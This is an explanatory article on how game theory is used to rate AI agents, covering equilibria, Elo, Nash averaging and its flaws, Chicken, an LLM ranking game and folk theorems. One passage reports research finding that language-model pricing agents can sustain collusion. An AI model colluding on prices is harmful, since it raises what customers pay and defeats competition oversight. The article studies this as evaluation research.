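# Multiple equilibria and mistaken beliefs: what game-theoretic evaluation can and cannot say about AI agents

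## What does it mean to evaluate an AI agent with game theory?

Game-theoretic evaluation is a family of methods for rating AI agents in situations where each agent's result depends on what the others do. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, from a Go engine to a language model haggling over a price. Game theory is the mathematical study of interdependent choices. The main idea evaluators borrow from it is to score an agent against opponents who each do the best they can for themselves, given what everyone else is doing, rather than against whichever opponents are available.

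A model's answer to an algebra problem is right or wrong no matter who else takes the test, but an opening offer that works on one negotiator can fail with another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* that when players' interests only partly conflict, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population of other agents. They had six language models play social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by free-riding although everyone does better if nobody does, and they ran every possible match-up. In one game, players could pay into a common pot, and one version also let them agree on binding side payments. In that version, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest average when all six models were equally common. The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. By the end, Qwen3-30B ranked second from last, playing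 the same way as before against a different mix of opponents.

Tests of this kind are still rare. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks that involve several agents among the hundreds on public leaderboard sites in April 2026.

### The basic vocabulary

Rock-paper-scissors can introduce most of the terms. The two people throwing are the players. Rock, paper and scissors are their strategies, and the payoffs are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Always throwing rock is a pure strategy, while throwing each with probability one third is a mixed strategy. Paper is the best response to rock, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A sale is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The buyer and seller both gain if they agree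 on a price that suits them, and neither gains if they don't.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two drivers approaching each other are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left, because either would cause a crash by switching to the right.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) drops Nash equilibrium's requirement that the players choose independently. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), describes a game between two concert-goers. The first gets 3 if both go to hear Bach and 2 if both go to hear Stravinsky. The second gets 2 for Bach and 3 for Stravinsky, and each gets 0 if they go separately. Suppose they toss a fair coin to pick the concert and both go to that one. Each then expects 2.5. If the first commits to Bach before the toss while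 her companion still follows the coin, they meet half the time and she expects 1.5. If she commits to Stravinsky, she expects 1. The same holds for her companion with the composers swapped. Neither gains by committing in advance to a fixed strategy, so the coin toss is a CCE. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the coin correlates their choices.

The difference between what a player would get by deviating and what she gets by staying put is her regret. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write it as

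$$\text{regret}_i(a_i, x) = u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the joint distribution over everyone's strategies, $x_{-i}$ is the same distribution with player $i$ left out, $a_i$ is the strategy player $i$ might switch to, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. For the first concert-goer, under the coin toss, the regret for Bach is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the regret for Stravinsky is −1.5. A joint distribution is a CCE exactly when no strategy of any player has positive regret. If the players also choose independently, it is a Nash equilibrium.

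### From agents to a payoff table

When AI agents such as Go programs or bidding bots play each other, evaluators estimate the payoffs because nobody can work them out from the rules of the game. They treat each whole agent as a single strategy, run every combination of agents many times, and record the average results in a table, called an empirical game. Choosing a strategy in this game means choosing which agent to use.

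Wellman and colleagues study a small case with three bidders and three goods, which are sold one after another to the highest bidder, who pays what it bid. Each bidder's strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to what it has already won. Three bidders with three strategies make 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. The researchers simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. The two middle columns below give their estimates of what one bidder earns, and the last column averages their figures over all nine pairs of rival strategies.

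| Fraction bid | Both rivals bid 0.3 | Both rivals bid 0.7 | Average over all rival pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 29.9 | 37.2 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 22.0 | 25.5 |

When everyone bids 0.3, nobody gains by bidding more, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in this game. But even in a game this simple, the best strategy depends on what the rivals bid. Against two rivals who bid 0.7, for example, the best of the three strategies is 0.5.

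The method can require a great many games. The number of combinations is the number of agents raised to the power of the number of players, so six agents in a three-player game make 216. The payoffs estimated for each combination are also noisy. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) shows that uncertainty about payoffs carries over into the rankings computed from them. It also derives how many games are enough for α-Rank, a ranking method that models agents displacing one another in an evolving population. The required number grows with the inverse square of the smallest payoff difference that the evaluator has to detect, so halving the difference quadruples the games. With two players, six agents each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a smallest difference of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 6,400 games per combination for 95 per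 cent confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer games may well be enough. Still, Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and they sensibly base their conclusions on aggregates rather than single match-ups.

A more basic risk with language models is that the table records moves they never made. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its benchmark. The software that extracted moves from the models' text had entered default values as if the models had chosen them, and the benchmark had compared play with the wrong equilibrium.

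An empirical game usually covers a small part of what players could do, as Wellman and colleagues stress. An agent missing from the table cannot appear in the equilibrium, however likely it is to turn up in practice, and running more games between the listed agents does not fix this.

### Averages, Elo and equilibrium ratings

Once the table is full, the evaluator has to summarize it as a rating, which gives each agent a number, or a ranking, which only puts the agents in order. The simplest rating is the plain average in the last column above. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, point out that averaging over all opponents implicitly makes the strong assumption that each is equally likely to appear.

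This makes the average depend on how the list was compiled. Suppose someone enters the 0.7 bidder four times instead of once, and rivals come at random from the enlarged list. On the survey's figures, the 0.3 bidder now averages 33.3 and the 0.5 bidder 33.6, so the 0.5 bidder takes over first place. No bidder has changed its behaviour, and the extra entries use a strategy that no sensible bidder would choose, since 0.3 earns more than 0.7 against every pair of rivals.

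Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, is more elaborate but has a related weakness. It gives each player one number, $r$, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability that player $i$ beats player $j$:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of the time. The Elo formula assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, which implies even odds between any two of them, although paper beats rock every time.

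They also examined three Go programs that earlier researchers had seen beat one another in a cycle. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo built on a network that judges positions won 70 per cent of its games against a version built on a network that proposes moves. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60 per cent of games. Elo ratings fitted to the results implied the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) names StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as other games with cycles in practice, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points to intransitive results in human chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed the system.

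Opponents can also be weighted using an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this for zero-sum games, calling it Nash averaging, and later work extended it to general-sum games in two forms. A payoff rating is a strategy's expected payoff when the other players follow a given equilibrium. For the auction, these ratings are 51.5, 44.2 and 28.9, the entries in the column where both rivals bid 0.3. A regret rating uses the formula above to measure how much a player would gain by switching from the equilibrium to the strategy being rated, with negative values indicating a loss. The regret ratings are 0, −7.3 and −22.6. The plain average produces the same ranking here, but the 0.3 bidder leads the 0.5 bidder by only 1.6, compared with 7.3 under the equilibrium weighting.

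At a Nash equilibrium the two kinds of rating differ only by a constant for each player, so they always rank a player's strategies in the same order. At a CCE they measure different things. The payoff rating of Marris and colleagues measures how well a strategy does when the joint distribution assigns it. The first concert-goer's payoff ratings are 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, because her companion is there too whenever she follows the coin. Her regret ratings were −1 and −1.5, because someone who ignores the coin sits alone half the time.

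### Ranking, prediction and safety

People put these numbers to three uses, and the uses ask different things of the equilibrium.

To rank agents, an evaluator needs a defensible way to weight opponents. An equilibrium can supply the weights, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone ever plays it. Much of the recent work on language models uses equilibria this way. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, argue that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers to prompts they write themselves, is most naturally a general-sum game with three players, two who pick models and one who picks prompts. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) computes equilibrium-based evaluations that vary with the context, so a model can come out ahead in mathematics and behind elsewhere.

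An equilibrium used to predict behaviour can be wrong, and the record with language models is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in one-shot social dilemmas, where the equilibrium is to free-ride. Five did so almost without exception, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents given several rounds tended to cooperate instead of converging to the Nash equilibria in two other games, one about sharing network capacity and one about firms choosing how much to produce. The agents cited fairness in their written reasoning. This is not conclusive evidence against equilibrium as a predictor, because cooperation that is not an equilibrium of a single round can be one when the players expect to meet again. Whether the prediction failed therefore depends partly on which game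 the analyst takes the agents to be playing.

Judging whether an agent is safe to deploy requires predicting its behavior and assessing how that behavior affects others, because a rating measures only how well the agent does for itself. For example, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) builds an empirical game from six pricing strategies for language-model agents. It finds two pure-strategy Nash equilibria and finds that collusion can persist among agents that each act rationally. A high rating in this game might please a seller, but a competition authority would want to know what customers end up paying and how the software behaves against a rival trying to take advantage of it, which game theorists measure as exploitability.

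Predictions and safety judgements rest on two assumptions. One is that the analyst knows which equilibrium the players are in. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria for drivers, and Liu and colleagues remark that it is unclear which of them an evaluator should use. Chicken has the same problem, since two drivers head straight for each other and either could be the one who swerves. Evaluators can pick an equilibrium by convention to produce a ranking, much as a football league decides how many points a draw is worth, but that convention doesn't help them predict what deployed agents will do.

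The other assumption is that beliefs about the other players are right, including the belief that they play an equilibrium at all. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, measured how much a mistake of this kind can lower an agent's score. They entered a rule-based agent in a competition with bargaining games, in which two players divide a sum of money that loses value with every round of delay. The score is the percentile of the agent's payoff among those other players have earned in the same position. Past play clustered near even splits, whatever the equilibrium division was, so the agent set its demands largely by what such players had earned. The researchers then replayed its games with a version that relied on equilibrium calculations alone. In replays where all the opponent's moves came from the logs, that version lost 418 to 678 rating points, or roughly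 five to eight percentile points. The replayed opponents could not react to the new policy, and the researchers warn that their effect sizes may be too large. A version that always proposed an even split lost about as much, so copying the most common behaviour was not enough without knowing what these opponents would accept.

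## When is a single rating enough?

Both assumptions matter less in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum expected payoff whichever equilibrium the opponent has in mind, and even if the opponent isn't playing one. Equilibria are also fairly quick to compute. But the guarantee covers only equilibrium strategies, and a ranking usually includes agents that are not part of any equilibrium. Their ratings can still depend on which equilibrium the evaluator picks.

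### One value, and strategies that can be swapped

Suppose one player chooses a mix $p$ over the rows of a payoff table and the other chooses a mix $q$ over the columns. The row player's expected payoff is $u(p,q)$ and the column player's is $-u(p,q)$. A cautious row player picks the mix whose worst case is best. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_p \min_q u(p,q) = \min_q \max_p u(p,q) = V$$

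The left side is the most the row player can guarantee herself, and the middle is the least the column player can hold her to. Since they are equal, the game has a single value, $V$, called the minimax value. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, because a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 breaks even on average, even if she announces the plan beforehand.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) proves that the Nash equilibria of these games are exactly the pairs of cautious strategies, so players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria, and the row player uses $p$ while the column player uses $q'$. The row player gets at least $V$, because $p$ guarantees it, and at most $V$, because $q'$ limits her to it. Neither player can do better by switching strategies, so $(p,q')$ is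 also an equilibrium. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

A poker program that follows an equilibrium strategy in both seats cannot lose on average, whoever it plays, but it may not win much. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only breaks even against somebody who always throws rock.

Schmid also shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, any properly computed average of two equilibria is another equilibrium. Such a game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, all with value $V$.

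### How Nash averaging works

Balduzzi and colleagues rate agents by turning the evaluation itself into a zero-sum game. For agents that play each other, they start from the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ and convert it to log-odds:

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

In log-odds, a 50 per cent chance of winning is 0, a 99 per cent chance is 4.6 and a 1 per cent chance is −4.6. Two imaginary players each choose an agent or a mix of agents. The first player's score is the log-odds of her choice beating the second player's, and his score is the negative of hers. Both have the same options, so the value of the game is 0, and an equilibrium mix is one that no agent beats on average.

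If there are several equilibrium mixes, the method uses the one with the greatest entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how evenly a mix spreads its weight. This mix is unique because the equilibria form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected log-odds against this mix, so it is a payoff rating as defined earlier.

This is meant to stop duplicates from affecting the result. In the paper's example, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then add a second copy of Z.

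| Agent | Plain average, one Z | Plain average, two Zs | Nash average, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y now has the highest plain average because it has more Zs to beat. The equilibrium still gives X and Y a third each and splits the remaining third between the two Zs, so all the agents remain tied.

For agents that take tests instead of playing each other, the rows are agents, the columns are tasks and the entries are scores. One imaginary player picks agents to make the score high and the other picks tasks to make it low. An agent's rating is its average score over the equilibrium mix of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues motivate this version with a small benchmark in which task 3b is a minor variant of task 3a:

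| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| Agent 2 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| Agent 3 | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding the variant, task 3b, reverses the order of the plain averages, but the Nash averages stay at 85.06 for Agents 1 and 3 and 85 for Agent 2. The game's equilibrium puts about 70 per cent of the weight on task 1, none on task 2 and the rest on task 3a.

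Benchmarks on real leaderboards overlap a lot. *BenchScope* (2026) examined 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and estimated that the six provide the equivalent of only 1.66 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

### The same value, different rankings

Consider three agents and two tasks, with these scores:

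| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −1 |

The player who picks agents always chooses A, since it scores highest on both tasks. A scores 0 on each task, so the player who picks tasks can't change the result, and every mix of tasks is part of an equilibrium. The game's value is 0 in all of these equilibria, but the ratings of B and C depend on the mix. If task 1 has weight $q$, B's rating is $q - 2$ and C's is $-1 - q$.

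| Weight on task 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −5/3 | −4/3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

B comes second when task 1 has more than half the weight, and C comes second when it has less. A's rating doesn't change with the weight. In general, interchangeability implies that any agent used in at least one equilibrium scores exactly $V$ against every equilibrium mix of tasks, and that no agent scores more. So a single rating is enough for any agent that some equilibrium uses, but it may not be enough for the rest, which could be most of the leaderboard.

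The maximum-entropy rule chooses the equilibrium that weights the tasks equally, so B and C tie at −1.5. Entering task 2 twice breaks the tie, even though Nash averaging was designed to prevent this kind of manipulation. Every mix of the three columns is still in equilibrium, and the most even mix gives each column a third of the weight. Task 2 and its copy together then have two thirds, so B falls to −5/3 and C rises to −4/3. Copying task 1 instead would have put B ahead.

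The example contradicts the task version of the invariance theorem as Balduzzi and colleagues state it, that redundant copies do not change ratings based on the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The theorem also has a version for agents that play each other, and a counterexample to it replaces the two tasks with two evenly matched top agents. The first beats B by log-odds of 1 and C by 2, the second beats B by 2 and C by 1, and B and C are evenly matched. Any mix of the two top agents is an equilibrium, and copying the second top agent changes B's rating from −3/2 to −5/3 and C's from −3/2 to −4/3.

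The gap is in the last step of the proof. The paper's lemma says that if you take an equilibrium of the original game and divide the copied strategy's weight between the copies in any proportion, you get an equilibrium of the enlarged game. Merging the copies takes you back. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the *maximum-entropy* equilibrium of one game becomes the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the other. Splitting a weight $p_n$ evenly between two copies adds $p_n \ln 2$ to the entropy. In the enlarged game the rule therefore picks the original equilibrium that maximizes

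$$H(p) + p_n \ln 2$$

instead of $H(p)$ alone. The extra term favours equilibria that lean on the copied strategy. In the example, it moves the weight on task 1 from 1/2 to 1/3.

The theorem holds if every equilibrium gives the copied strategy the same weight, because the extra term is then a constant. The simplest way to meet this condition is to require a unique equilibrium mix (for copied tasks, a unique mix of tasks). The X, Y and Z example meets it, so the method worked there. Liu and colleagues point out the same weakness in ordinary entropy: with one copy of A and $b$ copies of B, the most even mix gives B a total weight of $b/(1+b)$. They replace ordinary entropy with a measure that accounts for duplicates.

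*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) assumes throughout that games come from a regular distribution, meaning that a game drawn from it has a unique optimal strategy with probability one. Finely measured scores may well satisfy this condition, making the equilibrium unique, but coarse scores often won't. On a saturated benchmark, for example, where one model gets full marks on every task, any mix of tasks is in equilibrium, and the order of all the weaker models can depend on the mix.

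Uniqueness also doesn't make a rating stable. If A's score on task 2 changes from 0 to 0.01, the player who picks tasks puts everything on task 1, and B beats C, −1 to −2. If A instead scores 0.01 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, C beats B by the same margin. The value is 0 in both cases. With noisy scores, the order of B and C could depend on a measurement error in A's score.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump like this. They describe their continuity result as "quite weak" because it guarantees only that a team nobody can beat stays nearly unbeatable when the data change slightly. In their example, they add an ordinary ranking to a three-agent cycle and gradually strengthen it, and at one point the second agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5.

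### Nash averaging in practice

When there are many equilibria, the choice of algorithm also affects which one an evaluator finds. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared standard algorithms on small zero-sum games whose equilibria he could work out exactly. They included R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, and CFR+, a method from computer poker that averages the strategies it tries. On 162 randomly generated games where both converged, R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium every time, while CFR+ ended at one that spread probability less evenly in 94 per cent of them. Running CFR+ for longer on a test game moved it further from the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

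He also tried them on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game where the first player's equilibrium strategies differ in how often they bluff. R-NaD bluffed 18 per cent of the time and CFR+ about 7 per cent. Both strategies earn the same against a perfect opponent, and their payoffs differed by less than 0.02 against opponents who folded or called too often. The choice of algorithm hardly matters here to someone who wants a strategy to play. It matters more to an evaluator who uses the equilibrium to weight tasks, since it reverses second and third place in the A, B, C table.

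In the best-known use of Nash averaging, Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Their linear-programming solver returned a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the maximum-entropy one, which they say only that it should be possible to find. If the table has several equilibria, the ratings of the lower-placed agents may depend on which one the solver returns.

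Human performance tied for first, which was taken as a sign that agents had not yet surpassed people and that the suite was skewed towards games that suited the programs. The tie is weak evidence for these conclusions. All agents with positive weight in an equilibrium get the same rating, so a player who is unusually good at a few games on which the programs do badly can tie for first without being better overall.

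*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* repeated the exercise with eight programs. Four tied for first, and only four of the 54 games had any weight. One of the leaders, Rainbow, outscored each rival on a majority of the games, but its Nash average did not reflect this. When the researchers added a human and a random player, the human replaced one of the four leaders. Four games again had weight, but only Breakout was among the original four. The researchers also had to rescale the scores first, because Skiing's large negative scores would otherwise have given it all the weight.

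The same thing happened with language models. On AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark with eight tasks, the equilibrium put 86.5 per cent of the weight on online shopping and the rest on household chores. Under this weighting, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, although it came first on every task except shopping.

Weighting tasks as an adversary would makes sense if someone will choose tasks to make the agent perform badly. Most users won't choose tasks that way, and the researchers prefer voting methods in which every task counts. Liu and colleagues observe that theoretical benefits guided the original decision to treat tasks as an adversary.

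### What is lost in other games

Those benefits disappear when the players' interests are not directly opposed. The concert game from the previous section has no single value to report, because it has three equilibria that are worth different amounts to the first concert-goer. She gets 3 if both players go to Bach and 2 if both go to Stravinsky. In the third equilibrium, each player goes to their favourite with probability 3/5, and she expects 1.2.

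The equilibria are not interchangeable either. If she follows the Bach equilibrium and her companion follows the Stravinsky one, both get 0, even though each played an equilibrium strategy. Choosing Bach guarantees her no more than 0, whereas an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game always guarantees a player at least the value of the game. Maximum entropy is also no longer a justified way to choose between Nash equilibria, because they need not form a convex set and two of them can tie for the highest entropy.

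Nash equilibria are also harder to compute in general-sum games. Linear programming can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table. Schmid notes that finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. Coarse correlated equilibria are still easy to compute, but a game can have many of those as well.

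Zero-sum payoffs do not help once there are three players. Schmid points out that you can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and absorbs the others' gains and losses. The three-player version of Chatbot Arena from the previous section therefore falls outside the favourable case.

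## How can the same agents get opposite ratings from the same data?

In a general-sum game, the other players can do opposite things at different equilibria, which can turn a strategy's rating upside down. This happens even in Chicken, where each of the two drivers can only swerve or go straight. Liu and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
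|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −12, −12 |

### The three equilibria of Chicken

If the second driver swerves, the first does better by going straight (a payoff of 1 instead of 0). If the second goes straight, the first does better by swerving (−1 instead of −12). The same is true with the roles reversed, so the game has two pure equilibria, and in each exactly one driver swerves.

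There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the second driver swerves with probability $s$. The first driver then expects

$$\text{swerve: } 0\cdot s - 1\cdot(1-s) = s - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{straight: } 1\cdot s - 12\,(1-s) = 13s - 12$$

She will randomize only if her two expected payoffs are equal, which requires $s = 11/12$. By symmetry, she must also swerve with probability 11/12 for him to randomize. Each driver's expected payoff is −1/12, and they crash in one of every 144 games on average.

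The first driver's two strategies get these ratings:

| Equilibrium | Payoff rating: swerve | Payoff rating: straight | Regret rating: swerve | Regret rating: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goes straight, second swerves | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | −1 | −12 | 0 | −11 |
| Both swerve with probability 11/12 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 |

Going straight ranks first, last or equal, depending on the equilibrium. All three rankings come from the same exact payoffs, so running more games would not help us choose between them.

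The second driver's ratings are the mirror image. If "straight" is a program that can sit in either car, its rating at a pure equilibrium is +1 in one car and −12 in the other. Averaging over the two cars gives the same ratings at both pure equilibria, −0.5 for swerving and −5.5 for going straight. However, these are the plain averages over all opponents, which the equilibrium was supposed to improve on. They also conflict with the mixed equilibrium, where swerving and going straight tie.

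At a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the two kinds of rating can even give opposite rankings at the same equilibrium. Suppose the drivers toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, so that each expects a payoff of 0. A driver who commits in advance to swerving expects −0.5, and one who commits to going straight expects −5.5, so neither wants to commit and the coin toss is a CCE. The regret ratings are therefore −0.5 for swerving and −5.5 for going straight. The payoff ratings are −1 for swerving and +1 for going straight, because after the toss one driver always swerves while the other goes straight.

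A biased coin also works. If the second driver is the one to swerve with probability $w$, the first driver's regret ratings are $-w$ for swerving and $-11(1-w)$ for going straight. Going straight gets the higher rating when $w$ is above 11/12, and an evaluator can choose any $w$ from 0 to 1.

Many games have several equilibria. *General Social Agents* (2025) covers 1,487 symmetric two-player games for which the researchers needed a single prediction. Only 467 had exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy, and one game had 10,051. These figures understate the problem because they leave out asymmetric equilibria. Chicken would count as having only one equilibrium, since its two pure equilibria are not symmetric.

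### Seventeen language models and three kings

Liu and colleagues found the same conflict in real evaluation data. They built a three-player game called king-of-the-hill from 500 prompts and the answers of 17 language models. The prompts come from Arena-Hard, whose makers chose them to separate strong models. One player picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model and a "rebel" picks a model to challenge it.

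Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the answers. It compared each pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order in case it favoured whichever answer came first. The king's payoff is the average preference for its model's answer, on a scale from −1 to +1. The prompt player receives the absolute value of this preference, which rewards it for finding prompts that separate the two models. The rebel receives the negative of the king's payoff, except that it always gets −1 for picking the same model as the king. Without this penalty, both could choose the same strong model, leaving the prompt player no reason to prefer one prompt to another. A model's rating is the king's regret for choosing it.

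This game has 80 pure Nash equilibria. They come from five pairs of a prompt and a king, each of which is in equilibrium whichever of the other 16 models is the rebel. Gemini 1.5 Pro is king on two of the prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, on one. Flash's prompt asks for a small Python function that collects links.

All 16 choices of rebel are best responses to the same prompt and king, so they must all earn the rebel player the same payoff. The judge must therefore have preferred the king's answer to every other model's by the same margin. Each pure equilibrium thus depends on the judge's ratings for just one prompt out of 500.

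The rankings reverse here as they do in Chicken. In one equilibrium, the king chooses Claude and the rebel chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's regret rating is 0, the highest possible at a Nash equilibrium. If the king switched to Gemini, Gemini would be compared with itself and the king would earn 0, so Gemini's rating is minus Claude's winning margin. In another equilibrium, on a different prompt, the king chooses Gemini and the rebel chooses Claude, so Gemini's rating is 0 and Claude's is negative.

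The figure of 80 overstates the variety, since each of five situations is counted 16 times. Exact ties also occur easily when the judge chooses from five possible scores and the scale has a maximum. A finer scale might break many of them.

Liu and colleagues also computed 128 approximate mixed equilibria, in each of which the players can gain at most 0.01 by deviating. All 128 yield different ratings. One came from the researchers' own selection procedure, which the next section covers. They found the other 127 with a search designed to push the ratings apart, so the number is evidence of how much ratings can vary on the same data, but not of how often an evaluator would encounter that variation. Ratings differ even between the two equilibria on which the researchers base their main results. Three models tie for first place at the CCE but receive different ratings at the Nash equilibrium.

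The researchers warn that the judge may prefer its own answers, and they caution against treating the results as an objective assessment of the models. That possible bias is a serious concern for anyone who wants to know which model was best, because two of the three kings belong to the judge's own family. The models also date from mid-2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them. A different judge or newer models would probably produce different kings and a different number of equilibria. The example still shows that one table of real comparisons can support contradictory rankings.

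### Why repetition adds equilibria

Agents that meet more than once can base their behaviour on what happened before, which usually adds many equilibria. Rasmusen (1992) describes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes.

In a common version of the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them, at least approximately, any combination of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The combination must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of the outcomes in the payoff table produces it. It must also give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to as punishment. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves versions for players who value later payoffs less than earlier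 ones.

The proof works by threat. In a single round of Chicken, both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could go straight and get 1 instead of 0. Now suppose they play forever, and each driver swerves until the other goes straight, after which she goes straight in every round. Someone who breaks the arrangement gains 1 once. From then on the best he can do is swerve, for −1 a round. If a payoff one round later is worth $\delta$ times as much as one now, breaking the arrangement is worth

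$$1 - (\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

compared with 0 for keeping to it. This is no improvement if $\delta$ is at least 1/2, so both drivers keep swerving. The threat is also credible, because one driver going straight while the other swerves is already an equilibrium of a single round.

The same threat supports many other arrangements. The first driver could go straight in three rounds out of four and swerve in the other, while the second does the opposite. They would then average +0.5 and −0.5. The drivers could even both swerve for 23 rounds and deliberately crash in the 24th. Sufficiently patient drivers would crash as planned, because they would average −0.5 each, which is still better than the −1 a driver would average after avoiding the crash.

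An agent's rating can change completely from one of these equilibria to another. A program that retaliates in the way just described averages 0 against a copy of itself, and no other program could do better in the long run. Against a driver who always goes straight, it crashes in every round after the first and averages −12, while a program that always swerves gets −1. Both opponents are playing equilibrium strategies, since always going straight is a best response to a driver who always swerves. The retaliating program is joint first at one equilibrium and joint last at the other.

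Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a long but finite game can approximate any individually rational payoffs of the single round, if there is a small chance that the players' payoffs are not what they seem. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extend the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal of everyone's moves. Their main condition is that deviations by different players affect the signal differently, so players can tell whom to punish.

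These results are about every possible strategy. An empirical game may have few equilibria because nobody entered an agent that retaliates. Adding one could create an equilibrium that rates all the existing agents differently.

### Ratings, rankings and crashes

Ratings can change from one equilibrium to another without changing the ranking. Suppose a third program enters one-round Chicken. It always goes straight and pays a fine of 1 for speeding, so it gets 0 against a driver who swerves and −13 against one who goes straight. Its payoff rating in the first car is 0 at one pure equilibrium and −13 at the other, but it is always 1 below the program that goes straight without speeding. The choice of equilibrium therefore matters when choosing between swerving and going straight, but not when choosing between these two programs.

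A change in the ranking doesn't have to mean that the players risk lower payoffs, either. In the previous section's zero-sum example, agents B and C swapped places even though the players could take their strategies from different equilibria without lowering their payoffs. In Chicken, players who do this might crash. Schmid describes the game as two drivers at a crossroads who can each stop or go. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which the other stops, both go. With the payoffs used here, each driver expects +1 but gets −12.

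Drivers can also be lucky and both get 0 instead of the −1 they expected, if each follows the equilibrium in which only she swerves. But if each chooses between the two pure equilibria by tossing her own coin, all four outcomes are equally likely and each driver's average payoff is −3.

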